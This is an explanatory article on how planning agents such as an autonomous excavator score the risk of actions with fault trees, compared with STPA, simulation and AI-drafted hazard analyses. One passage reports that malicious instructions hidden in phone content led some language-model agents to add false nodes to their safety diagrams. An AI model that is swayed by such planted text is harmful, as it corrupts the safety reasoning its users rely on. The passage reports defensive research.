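# Choosing safe actions with fault trees: how planning agents score risk

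## What the method does and the ideas it rests on

A planning agent uses a model to predict the results of its possible actions, then chooses among those actions. One example is a tracked robot excavator that drives itself across a building site. Suppose a trench lies between the excavator and its work area. The excavator can drive straight on, turn gently, slow down, or stop and scan the ground ahead. The trench may be half a metre from its mapped position, the slope of the ground is uncertain, and the excavator will fall over if it tilts too far. Before each move, the agent has to work out which options are too risky.

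The method gives every move a risk score. The agent predicts where the move could lead, estimates the probability of each hazard there, multiplies that probability by how bad the hazard would be, and adds up the results. A hazard is a state that is an accident or leads to one, such as an excavator toppling. The hazard probabilities come from fault trees, which are diagrams of AND and OR gates that show which combinations of conditions produce a hazard. Seward, Pace and Agate (2007) gave the fullest early description of this method in *Safe and effective navigation of autonomous robots in hazardous environments* and tried it on a simulated excavator.

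### The procedure in five steps

The agent runs through the same cycle at every decision:

1. Estimate the present state. Sensor readings, maps and the last action together give a probability for each situation the agent may be in.
2. Predict the outcomes of each action. For every move on the list, a model gives the probability of each state that could follow.
3. Compute the hazard probabilities. The probabilities of the predicted conditions go in at the bottom of a fault tree, and the probability of the hazard comes out at the top. Each hazard has its own tree.
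4. Weight and add. The agent multiplies each hazard's probability by its severity, a positive number for how bad the hazard is if it occurs. The sum over all hazards is the action's risk score.
5. Choose. The agent sets the risk scores against the progress each action makes on the task, and takes the action with the best balance.

Alongside these steps, Seward and colleagues drew a check on the integrity of the assessment itself, but their flow chart of the computation doesn't include it. The omission matters because the steps run in series. If step 1 puts the trench in the wrong place with high confidence, the score will be wrong even if the arithmetic in steps 3 and 4 is perfect.

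### States, actions and beliefs

The first two steps use a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty. It consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′ at the next time step. The reward function R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action. The description of the present state therefore has to include anything from the past that still matters, such as rain that softened the edge of the trench an hour ago.

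For safety, the description of the system's state must cover the surroundings as well as the machine. Seward and colleagues use state variables for the vehicle's position, speed and tilt, any faults in its components, the obstacles around it, the condition of the ground and the weather. The number of states grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables with four possible values each give more than a million combinations. This is one reason to work with the probabilities of single variables where possible, as a fault tree does.

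The agent's transition model supplies the transition probabilities. A simplified example in the 2007 paper starts with the excavator moving at medium speed over rough ground. A gentle turn leads to smooth ground with probability 0.8 and to more rough ground with probability 0.2. Driving straight on at low speed leads to very rough ground with probability 0.9 and brings the machine close to a person with probability 0.1.

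The excavator assigns only a 95% probability to being on rough ground at medium speed. An ordinary Markov decision process assumes that the agent can read its state directly. The partially observable form drops that assumption and adds a set of possible observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation after each action and resulting state. The agent maintains a belief, a probability distribution over the states it may be in, and updates it as observations arrive.

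In an example with invented numbers, the agent starts with a 0.5 probability that the bank ahead is steep. Its scanner reports "steep" 90% of the time on steep ground and 20% of the time on gentle ground. After one such report, the agent revises the probability of steep ground to 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.82. Tracking beliefs this way also gives the agent a reason to stop and scan again. A second scan doesn't move the excavator, but it can make clear whether a doubtful move is safe or dangerous.

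### Risk as probability and severity

Seward and colleagues define risk as the combination of an accident's likelihood and its severity. This definition is standard in safety engineering, and the glossary of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) words it almost identically. The definition does not specify how to combine the two, but the risk score multiplies them. This makes it an expected loss, the average harm per decision if the agent could face the same choice many times. The 2007 paper writes severity as a negative penalty, so its sum is the risk score with a minus sign, a safety value where higher means safer.

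Engineers have also combined probability and seriousness in other ways. *Hazard Analysis Techniques for Mobile Construction Robots* (Seward, Bradley and Margrave, 1994) describes a common method that ranks each failure from 1 to 10 for probability, seriousness and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three ranks. The result is useful for deciding what to fix first, but it is a poor basis for choosing actions because real probabilities can differ by a factor of a hundred thousand, while their ranks can differ only by a factor of ten.

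The glossary in the same 1994 paper defines risk as also depending on how likely the hazard is to cause an accident. For example, an excavator that leans past its limit may still settle back on its tracks. The 2007 score uses a single probability for each hazard, so the agent's builder must account for the chance of recovery in either the fault tree or the severity number.

Multiplying probability by severity gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm rated 1,000 the same score as a one-in-ten chance of a harm rated 10, and not everyone accepts this. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error on a measure that depends on the spread or the bad tail of outcomes as well as the average. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one such measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss in a specified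 worst fraction of cases. Constrained reinforcement learning measures harm separately from reward. In its standard form, which *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) sets out, the agent maximises reward while keeping expected harm below a threshold.

The plain product of probability and severity is still in use. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (Gezer, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner for autonomous ships that scores points along each candidate path for the risk of collision and grounding. It replaces the fault tree with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities, which gives a range of possible severities for each event instead of one number. The planner adds the average severity to the cost of the path and rejects any stretch where the risk rises above a fixed limit. *CASEL* (2026) applies the product to software agents that call outside tools,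 multiplying the probability that a proposed call is invalid by the harm if it is wrong, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. The conditions at the bottom are called basic events. Gates connect them. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does.

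The simplest example in the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* by Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), written for NASA, has two gates and three basic events. A tree of the same shape can describe a collision between the excavator and a person. The top event occurs if a person is in the path AND the machine fails to stop. The machine fails to stop if the scanner misses the person OR the brakes fail. Suppose the probabilities are 0.1 for a person in the path, 0.05 for a missed detection and 0.02 for brake failure, and that the three events are independent. Then:

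- failure to stop: 1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.02) = 0.069
- collision: 0.1 × 0.069 = 0.0069

A cut set is a group of basic events that together are enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event leaves a group that is no longer enough. This tree has two minimal cut sets: a person in the path with a missed detection, and a person in the path with failed brakes. Analysts usually estimate the probability of the top event by adding the probabilities of the minimal cut sets, as Stamatelatos and colleagues explain. Here that gives 0.005 + 0.002 = 0.007, which is slightly too high because the sum double-counts the case where all three events occur. The error is small only when the basic events are rare.

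Cut sets are useful even without probabilities. A minimal cut set with one member would mean that a single failure is enough to cause the accident, and this tree has no such set. Both of its minimal cut sets include the person in the path, so a move that keeps well away from people rules out the collision, however unreliable the scanner and the brakes are.

In a conventional fault tree, most basic events are component failures. When Seward and colleagues drew trees for the excavator, they found that most branches led to features of the site and to the robot's limited ability to perceive them. A basic event in a planning agent's tree is therefore usually a state variable with a dangerous value. In the tree for toppling, for example, one basic event is too steep a tilt. The probability of such an event depends on the action the agent is considering, so the agent can use the tree to compare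 actions.

This example compares two moves, again with invented numbers. Driving straight on leaves the collision probability at 0.0069. Turning away from the person reduces the probability that a person is in the path to 0.01, and the collision probability to 0.00069, but it brings the tracks closer to the trench. A collision has a severity of 100, and toppling has a severity of 40.

| Move | Probability of collision | Probability of toppling | Risk score |
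|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.0069 | 0.005 | 0.69 + 0.20 = 0.89 |
| Turn away | 0.00069 | 0.03 | 0.07 + 1.20 = 1.27 |

The turn is ten times safer for the person but still scores worse. If toppling had a severity of 10 instead of 40, the scores would be 0.74 and 0.37, and the turn would score better. A fault tree can't show which severity is right, so people have to choose these numbers, and their choice can change which action the machine takes.

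A fault tree covers one top event and only the causes that the analyst thought realistic, so Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that it does not model everything that can go wrong. Each event in the tree either happens or does not, so a continuous quantity such as tilt needs a cut-off.

### From the design office to the robot

H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in 1962 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. It spread through the American aerospace industry, but NASA held back. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, an early calculation for Apollo gave an unacceptably low probability of success, which discouraged the agency from using numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry took up such methods after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had run a system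 safety course for its staff and contractors since 1975, published the industry's standard text, the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981). In all this work, people used the trees to help them make decisions about a design or a plant.

The use of fault trees in a robot's own decisions came out of a project at Lancaster University in England. In the early 1990s engineers there built LUCIE, the Lancaster University Computerised Intelligent Excavator, which could dig a trench without a driver. Zhang, Bradley and Seward (1993), in *Safety critical systems for robot excavation*, made a first study of its hazards and divided the space around it into six zones, with the greatest danger inside the reach of the arm. A year later Seward and colleagues introduced fault trees as a tool for designers. They said the technique's main failing was that it traces the causes of an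 accident but does not identify which accidents to analyse, so another method has to supply that list.

Safety became more pressing once the excavator could travel. Seward and Quayle (1996), in *System Architectures and Safety for Mobile Construction Robots*, reported that automatic control of the tracks had made it fully mobile for the first time. Nobody could prove in advance that the digging software would always behave safely, because it relied on rules of thumb, users might need to retrain it, and building sites are unpredictable. Seward, Margrave and colleagues (1996), in *LUCIE the Robot Excavator*, proposed a separate software module, the "safety manager", that would monitor the surroundings, decide whether to permit behaviour that might affect safety, and block actions that might create a hazard. Fault trees were still part of the design stage, where a software tool used them to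 calculate the probability of accidents.

*Development of a safety manager for an autonomous mobile robot* (Pace and Seward, 1998) describes the module. By the time of *Safety analysis of autonomous excavator functionality* (Seward, Pace and colleagues, 2000), the module was central to the control system and responsible for all aspects of operational safety. *An Approach to Safety for a Robotic Excavator* (Pace and Seward, 2000) describes how to handle safety at several levels of control.

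The 2007 scheme gives each action a safety value, which the agent weighs against progress towards the target. A module that blocked every action that might create a hazard would stop the excavator from working, because almost any movement on a building site carries some risk. The probabilities used in the agent's decisions come from fault trees that engineers had drawn to understand the excavator's hazards. Seward and colleagues wrote the paper by invitation, after correspondence with James Albus of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and extended his control architecture to deal with uncertainty.

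## Building fault trees that an agent can query

People draw the fault trees before the agent starts work. They list the hazards, trace each one to its causes, and stop at conditions whose probability the agent can estimate as it works, because fixed failure rates alone would give every action the same score.

### From hazards to conditions the agent can sense

In 2007 Seward and colleagues listed only three classes of hazard for the excavator: collision with an object on the surface, collision with an underground object while digging, and toppling. In 1994 Seward and colleagues had proposed a way to draw up a longer list, starting from keywords for harms such as crushing, trapping, electrocution and hearing loss. Some of the keywords came from a draft British standard for earth-moving machinery. A team goes through the machine's work with the keywords and asks where each harm could arise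 before drawing fault trees for the causes. By 2000 Seward and colleagues were also building a model of the system before they defined any hazards.

The 1994 paper separates hazards that come from the robot's own energy, such as the arm hitting a person, from those the robot creates by acting on something else, such as knocking over a container of toxic material. The 2007 list has no separate entry for the container, so an agent using it would treat the spill as a surface collision, with whatever severity its builders gave to collisions.

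The next step is to work down from each hazard to its causes. One of the 2007 trees covers failure to interpret a field of obstacles. Its branches include a wrong estimate of an obstacle's width, a wrong distance between two obstacles, no allowance for the room the excavator needs to turn, and too much weight on the nearest obstacle relative to the others. None of the causes in this tree is a broken component. Other causes lie in the terrain. Poor traction makes the excavator drift off its expected path, and rough ground disturbs the sensors, so the software misreads their data.

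A fault tree that helps a designer may still be useless to an agent. If the tree lists "incorrect calculation of distance between obstacles", a designer can fix the calculation, but the agent can't tell that it is making this mistake. The builder therefore has to replace that event with something the agent can observe, such as the spread of its distance estimates or the health of its laser scanner. Seward and colleagues allow for such state variables, whose values reflect how far the agent can trust each sensor or actuator.

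The agent's hardware determines what it can observe. The excavator had position sensors on its joints and tracks, a two-axis tilt sensor, a scanning laser, a compass, and satellite positioning accurate to about 25 millimetres horizontally. These can measure tilt and location and detect nearby obstacles, but none can detect a buried pipe before the bucket reaches it. A fault tree for underground collisions would have to rely on site maps and the agent's uncertainty about them.

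### The toppling tree

The clearest example in the 2007 paper is the tree for toppling. The excavator may topple if the ground tilts beyond the limit for normal driving. It may also topple at a smaller tilt if it is rocking. Either a sudden rotation or speed on rugged ground can set it rocking. Five yes-or-no variables are enough to write this down:

- L: the tilt is above the limit
- S: the tilt is above the smaller limit
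- R: the machine rotates suddenly
- V: the speed is high
- G: the ground is rugged

The tree is then a Boolean function:

toppling = L OR (S AND (R OR (V AND G)))

Multiplying out the brackets gives L OR (S AND R) OR (S AND V AND G). The minimal cut sets are therefore {L}, {S, R} and {S, V, G}. The table applies the function to example situations, with invented limits of 25 and 15 degrees.

| Tilt | Sudden rotation | High speed | Rugged ground | Toppling hazard |
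|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27° | no | no | no | yes, through {L} |
| 18° | yes | no | no | yes, through {S, R} |
| 18° | no | yes | yes | yes, through {S, V, G} |
| 18° | no | yes | no | no |
| 12° | yes | yes | yes | no |

The cut sets show what the agent can still do about the hazard. On an 18-degree slope, S is true however the excavator drives, but the agent controls its speed and turns. A slow, gentle move rules out both cut sets that contain S. On a 27-degree slope, careful driving doesn't help, so the agent has to avoid driving onto it.

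L and S are two cut-offs on the same tilt measurement, so L is never true without S. Treating them as independent events gives the wrong probability for the hazard. A single tilt variable with three bands avoids the problem.

Suppose the excavator falls over while spinning on the 27-degree slope. Both {L} and {S, R} were true. Engineers who revise the tree after the accident need to know which of them caused the fall, but the tree alone does not settle this. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) addresses the question using Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causality, a formal account of when one event caused another, and shows how minimal cut sets give rise to actual causes.

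The toppling tree has no event for the position of the arm or the load in the bucket, although both shift the excavator's centre of gravity. It also has no event for a trench edge giving way under the tracks. The tree includes a trench's effect only through the tilt it produces.

### Choosing the thresholds

A wrong cut-off for any of the five variables can do as much damage as a missing branch. If the tilt limit is too high, the agent will accept slopes that can tip it over, and if it is too low, the agent will refuse ground it could cross safely. Engineers often add a margin, but a margin on one hazard distorts the comparison with the others. If the builder sets the tilt limit five degrees low to be careful and leaves the collision tree as it is, the agent will overestimate the risk of toppling and may pass closer to people to avoid a slope that would have held it. Caution about how bad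 a fall would be belongs in the severity number, where it is visible.

A cut-off also loses information. With a limit of 25 degrees, a tilt of 24.9 degrees counts as safe, while 25.1 and 40 count as equally dangerous. Uncertainty makes the change at the limit more gradual, because the agent works with the probability that the tilt exceeds the limit. With the smaller limit of 15 degrees and a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, a predicted tilt of 14 degrees has a 37% chance of exceeding the limit, and a predicted tilt of 16 degrees has a 63% chance. Better information makes the change more abrupt, even though the physics of toppling stays the same. If the standard deviation falls to half a degree, the chances become 2% and 98%.

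More bands reduce the loss. The tilt that an excavator can take falls gradually as it drives faster or over rougher ground, and the toppling tree approximates this curve with two limits. A third or fourth limit would follow the curve more closely, but it would also add basic events and cut sets for someone to check.

The direction of tilt also matters. In the 2007 simulations, the excavator lined itself up with the slope as it neared its target because it is more stable along its length than across it. The published tree has a single tilt variable with no direction, so the working version presumably distinguished forward from sideways tilt. A tree for a real machine should have a separate limit for each.

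### Accidents in which nothing fails

The main objection to fault trees is that accidents can happen when every part works as its designers intended. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has based a rival method on this objection. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that fault tree analysis and other traditional tools are based on the assumption that accidents come from failed components. Many losses now come from interactions between parts that have not failed, from software that follows its specification exactly, and from poor management decisions.

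Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. During a restart, operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. Meanwhile, the liquid in a connected vessel rose too high, and an automatic protection system closed the outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare. This also trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded. Operators and designers had believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

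*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a case closer to robotics, the Mars Polar Lander, which had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown. These sensors normally produced false signals as the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software took the signals for a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. Leveson and Thomas blame the habit of splitting a system into parts, studying each part alone and combining the results. This works only if the parts behave the same way alone as together and no feedback loops connect them.

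System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an alternative to fault tree analysis, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts first name the losses and hazards, then draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback it returns. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, or to give it at the wrong time. Finally, they look for scenarios that would lead to such a command. In one common scenario, the controller's model of the process no longer matches the process, which in a planning agent means that the agent has a false belief.

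The objection is weaker against the excavator's trees than against ordinary ones, because the basic events in the excavator's trees do not have to be faults. Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, applies STPA to warehouse robots at Amazon and describes a hazard in which every component stays within its specification. The robot is supposed to issue a stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person inside its braking distance, but with 15 people and 8 robots in the scene, the delays add up to 116 milliseconds. A fault tree can express this with one AND gate joining two conditions the robot can measure, a person within braking distance and a response delay above 100 milliseconds. But a tree can't prompt anyone to think of the delay in the first place, and STPA has the advantage there.

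Negri also shows that STPA can supply conditions for a robot to check as it works. The analysis yields speed limits of 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person and 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre. A supervisor module would watch for trouble and respond at one of four levels, whereas the baseline robot can only carry on or make an emergency stop. The design is still a proposal, and as of March 2026 Amazon had not scheduled a pilot with ten robots.

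Defenders of fault trees reply that a good analysis of control loops can itself become a tree. A 2014 message to a safety engineers' mailing list, *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, describes an attempt using the example pressure vessel from the *Fault Tree Handbook*. The writer's group analysed the causes in the vessel's control loops, then mechanically rewrote the result as a tree. The writer says this tree was more complete than both the handbook's tree and Leveson's own. The writer also reports that Daniel Jackson, using the modelling language Alloy on an example from one of Leveson's books, found problems that STPA had missed. The post is informal and its writer is a party to the dispute, but the conversion it describes is plausible. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, set out to give STPA a formal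 structure. An unsafe command written formally, such as "no stop command while a person is within braking distance", looks much like a cut set that includes the agent's own action. Singh, in *New Safety Analysis method as combination of STAMP & FTA*, combined fault trees with the accident model behind STPA. The combined method found all the hazards that the conventional one did, plus one caused by a time delay.

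The evidence that STPA finds more scenarios than older methods is weaker than its advocates once suggested. Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in every comparison STPA had found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many others, for less effort. Eight years later Leveson acknowledges that there are very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, in which a team asks how each part of a process could deviate from its plan. In the comparison she rates best, at a fertiliser plant, an expert HAZOP team had generated 436 actions before the plant opened but missed a valve requirement that contributed to a hydrogen fire. The researchers concluded that STPA had covered matters that HAZOP had not adequately considered, but they did not test fault trees.

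STPA also can't replace the tree inside the agent. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, and rejects defining it by probability and severity. That suits a design review, where the aim is to remove every unsafe command the analysts can find. But an excavator choosing between two imperfect moves needs numbers to determine which is worse. It makes sense to use STPA or a similar method to find the conditions, and a tree to combine them.

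### Who or what supplies the hazard knowledge

In 1994 Seward and colleagues assumed that an experienced team of engineers, software specialists and safety experts would do the analysis. They recognized that the result would depend on what the team already knew, which is a weakness. Manual analysis is also slow, and each design change can mean redrawing the trees. Researchers have since tried using AI models to do some or all of the work.

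Language models can draft the trees. *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains fault trees for 126 scenarios in 24 fields, including aerospace and power. Experts wrote three of the trees by hand. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the other 123, using the experts' trees as examples, and experts reviewed every draft. The finished trees average 140 nodes, so using models to draft them saves experts a lot of manual writing.

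The benchmark built on these trees tests whether a model can use a finished tree to diagnose a malfunction. In each of its 3,130 test cases, the model questions a simulated user who answers vaguely and later corrects an earlier answer. The model passes only if it finds exactly the right set of faults. On a sample of 372 cases, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 53.76%, and GPT-5 passed 50.27%. For four of the five models, the most common mistake was poor planning, such as asking again about a fault the user had already described. Misreading the tree accounted for between 7% and 16% of errors. A planning agent can avoid these errors by evaluating its tree with ordinary code, but it would still depend on the quality of the drafted trees, which these scores do not measure.

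*Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition* (Kim, Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds fault trees for nuclear plants. A language model reads a description of the plant and fills in a schema of functions, configurations, systems, components and failure modes, choosing the failure modes from a fixed list. An analyst corrects the schema, and then rules, rather than the model, turn it into a tree. Components that must all work go under an OR gate, since any one failure is enough to make the system fail, and redundant components go under an AND gate.

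Kim and colleagues score a generated tree by comparing its minimal cut sets with those of an expert's tree. Precision is the share of generated cut sets that are in the expert's tree, recall is the share of the expert's cut sets that are in the generated tree, and the F1 score combines the two. They have not yet reported any results, but the toppling tree shows a problem with this measure. Suppose one draft omits the condition that speed is dangerous only on rugged ground. Its cut sets are {L}, {S, R} and {S, V}, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. A second draft omits sudden rotation and has only {L} and {S, V, G}, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 score of 0.8. The second draft scores higher even though it would let the excavator rotate suddenly on an 18-degree slope, while the first would only make it drive too slowly on smooth slopes. If an agent will act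 on the tree, the score should penalize a missing danger far more than a false alarm.

Leveson's objection also applies fully to the schema. Its failure modes are events such as a pump failing to start. Drafting trees for an excavator would require a list of terrain conditions and perception errors, which people would have to write.

An agent can also draw its own diagram while it works. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* by Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), a language model that operates a phone or runs code first draws a causal influence diagram. The diagram links outside circumstances and the agent's decisions to good and bad outcomes, such as "privacy violation". Software checks it for loops and disconnected pieces. Before each action, the agent reads a text list of the nodes and links with their descriptions, and it may revise the diagram after each observation.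 The diagram has no gates to evaluate, so the agent weighs the risks in words.

Revision made a large difference when the danger became apparent only during the task. On a benchmark of phone tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o refused 80.0% of the 35 risky tasks with revision and 37.1% without it. In one of these tasks, the user asks the agent to follow a friend's suggestion, and the messages on the phone are about a theft. On a code benchmark, where the danger is usually visible from the start, the rates were 46.9% with revision and 46.4% without it. The method roughly tripled the cost of each action, and on harmless phone tasks, two of the 2024 models tested lost up to 14% in success rate compared with simpler prompts.

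A fault tree fixed in advance would have no branch for the friend's messages unless an analyst had thought of something like them. However, the agent can't edit a fixed tree, so text on a screen can't lead it to add false branches. Diagrams that the agent can edit are open to this attack. When Hahm and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the material on the phone, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes added false nodes to their diagrams.

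The last option is to train a model to judge hazards directly, without a diagram. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) trains small models to do this for household robots. Each model takes an image of the scene and a proposed action, such as watering a plant that stands above a power strip. It judges whether the action is risky, assigns one of seven risk types, and describes the hazard. People still wrote the first scenarios, GPT-5.1 produced variants, and an image generator turned these into 15,100 training pairs.

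On 329 test cases with real photographs, the larger model's verdict was right 54.3% of the time. The best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 58.4%. About half the cases are risky, so answering "risky" every time would score about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to this, calling 83.3% of the harmless cases risky. People scored 85.6% on a sample of the cases. Stronger models have come out since, but a judge this inaccurate could not replace even a crude fault tree in a setting that engineers understand well.

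Choi and colleagues also found a reason to give a planning model more than a verdict. The model chose a suitable precaution 90.4% of the time when it was given the correct risk type and hazard, but only 28.4% of the time when both were wrong. A fault tree provides this kind of detail because the cut set behind a high probability contains the conditions that the agent has to change. The trained judge is also limited to the current camera view, so it will miss a lit stove outside the frame. A tree takes its basic events from the agent's belief, which can still include a stove that the robot saw a minute ago.

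## Predicting what each action leads to

A fault tree calculates the probability of a hazard from the probabilities of basic events, which have to come from somewhere else. For the toppling tree, the agent must predict how steep and rugged the ground will be after each possible move, how fast the machine will be going and whether it will rotate suddenly. The agent has to make these predictions while also being uncertain about the current situation.

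A weighted sum combines the two uncertainties. If b(s) is the agent's belief that the present state is s, then the probability of being in state s′ after action a is

P(s′ | a) = Σ b(s) × T(s, a, s′)

where the sum runs over every state the agent may be in. In the 2007 example, the excavator is 95% sure of its present state, from which a gentle turn leads to smooth ground with probability 0.8. Suppose that in the remaining 5% of cases it is on very rough ground, and the same turn leads to smooth ground with probability 0.2 (an invented figure). The prediction is then 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. The agent repeats this for every action on its list.

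The builder can obtain the transition probabilities by writing them down, by running a simulation, or by training a model on data.

### Writing the probabilities down

Seward and colleagues wrote their observation function and transition model as Bayesian networks. The observation function infers the probable values of the state variables from sensor readings and site maps. The transition model then uses those values to predict what they will be after each action.

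A network needs far fewer numbers than a full table. Five variables with four values each make 1,024 states, so a full transition table for a single action has more than a million entries. In a network, each variable has its own table covering only the variables that directly affect it. If each of the five depends on two others, the tables have 5 × 4² × 4 = 320 entries in total.

The prediction also helps the agent interpret its next sensor readings. In the 2007 design, the agent's certainty about its state rises when the readings match the prediction and falls when they conflict with it. If the predicted move is half a metre but satellite positioning shows that the excavator moved 30 centimetres, its tracks may be slipping on soft ground.

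Map errors affect the prediction in the same way. In some of the 2007 simulations, the excavator's map included the trench, but the trench's mapped position had a standard deviation of either 0.25 or 0.5 metres. If the errors are normally distributed, a move that ends one metre short of the mapped edge has a 0.003% chance of reaching the real edge with the better map and a 2.3% chance with the worse one. The simulated excavator steered away from the trench earlier when its map was worse, although it had no rule about poor maps.

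A fault tree can use written probabilities directly, and an engineer can read any table and challenge it. Written probabilities can also cover events that nobody has recorded, such as a collapse at a site where the ground has always held. But filling in the tables takes work. Seward and colleagues call the transition function problematic because it needs a probability for each value of each variable under every possible action. With 20 actions, the 320 entries become 6,400. It is also easy to overlook a missing link in the network. Without a link from rain to traction, the agent will predict the same grip on wet clay as on dry clay.

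### Running a simulation

A simulator replaces the tables with a program that works out what would happen. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and two colleagues gave one to a small wheeled robot called an e-puck. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) calls it a consequence engine. Every half-second, a tracking system sends the engine the positions of the robot and the other robots nearby. The engine simulates each candidate action, evaluates the result and sends the evaluation to the robot's controller. It runs alongside the controller and only rules actions out, according to Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014).

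The further ahead the robot simulates each action, the fewer actions it can test. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of movement in each half-second. That was enough to test about 30 actions for ten seconds each, during which the robot could travel at most a metre. Simulating 20 seconds ahead would have halved the number of actions.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the evaluation with a scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). In their example, a robot and a person are near a hole. If the robot stands still or turns left, it scores 0 for itself, but the person falls in and scores 10. If it moves ahead and to the right, it bumps into the person at low speed and keeps them out of the hole, which scores 4 for both. A rule that puts the person's outcome first selects the collision. These scores measure severity but not probability, because the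 engine simulates each action once and treats the result as certain. The real robots instead scored a grid of target points by distance to the goal, with adjustments for danger.

In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) tested the engine in a corridor. One e-puck had to cross an arena 2.2 metres long and 1 metre wide while five others wandered around. The aim was to stay at least 22 centimetres from every other robot. For comparison, the same robot drove straight for the far end and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something close. Both versions started from the same positions, in 54 runs each with real robots and 88 each in simulation.

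| Average per run | Real robots, sensors only | Real robots, with engine | Simulated, sensors only | Simulated, with engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time with another robot too close | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.35% |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Time to cross | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |

The engine made the real robot much safer, but its crossing took 61% longer. The conditions were also very favourable. The simulator contained an exact copy of the program that controlled the other robots, and a motion-capture system supplied their positions almost without error. A simulator could not contain an exact copy of a pedestrian's intentions. The 0.35% also leaves out some failures, because Blum and colleagues discarded the 10–20% of purely simulated runs in which robots got stuck on walls or occasionally on each other.

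Looking further ahead does not always help. Prediction errors grow with time, and over a long enough period almost every path brings the robot close to another robot, so an engine that rejects all such paths would leave it unable to move. Blum and colleagues let the horizon vary between 7.5 and 15 seconds for each action. The horizon grows by half after a safe result and shrinks by a fifth after a dangerous one, in which case the simulation runs again at once. This keeps the robot moving, but it can also hide a danger. If a 12-second simulation ends in a near miss at 11 seconds, the repeat stops at 9.6 seconds and misses it. The robot then relies on a later update to find the problem in time.

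The engine also assumes that the other robots don't make predictions of their own. Mathias Schmerling of the Humboldt University of Berlin tried the experiment with two robots that each had an engine. According to Robohub's *the pedestrian experiment*, they sometimes kept sidestepping into each other's way, like two pedestrians who meet on a pavement.

To estimate the probabilities in a fault tree, the agent would have to simulate each action many times. Each run would start from a state drawn at random from the agent's belief and include random disturbances, such as a slipping track. The agent would then check the tree against every simulated path and count the runs in which each condition is true. If the toppling condition is true in 3 of 20 runs, its estimated probability is 0.15. This method also preserves correlations between conditions, because a boulder that makes the ground rugged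 in one run also tilts the machine in that run.

Simulation needs many runs to detect hazards reliably. The 2014 budget would have allowed ten runs for each of three actions, and a hazard with a true probability of 0.2 fails to appear in ten runs about 11% of the time. Faster computers allow more runs, but simple sampling still tends to miss rare events. Simulation is the best choice where the physics is well understood and the objects affect one another in ways that would take a lot of work to tabulate, such as several robots swerving around each other between two walls.

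### Anticipating situations before planning

The consequence engine tests one action at a time, but some dangers arise only from a sequence of actions. A household robot can safely pick up a plastic bowl and carry it across the kitchen, then start a fire by setting it down beside a hot cooking plate. *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots* (Ertle, 2013) addresses such hazards with a cognitive architecture, a software framework that combines perception, learning, anticipation and planning.

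The architecture predicts the situation that each available action would produce, then the situations that the next possible actions would produce, and so on, building a branching network of possible futures. Before the planner chooses an action, a separate risk server assigns a risk value to each situation in the network. The planner adds up these values along possible routes and searches for a route to the goal with a low total risk, so a fire risk three steps away can count against the first step.

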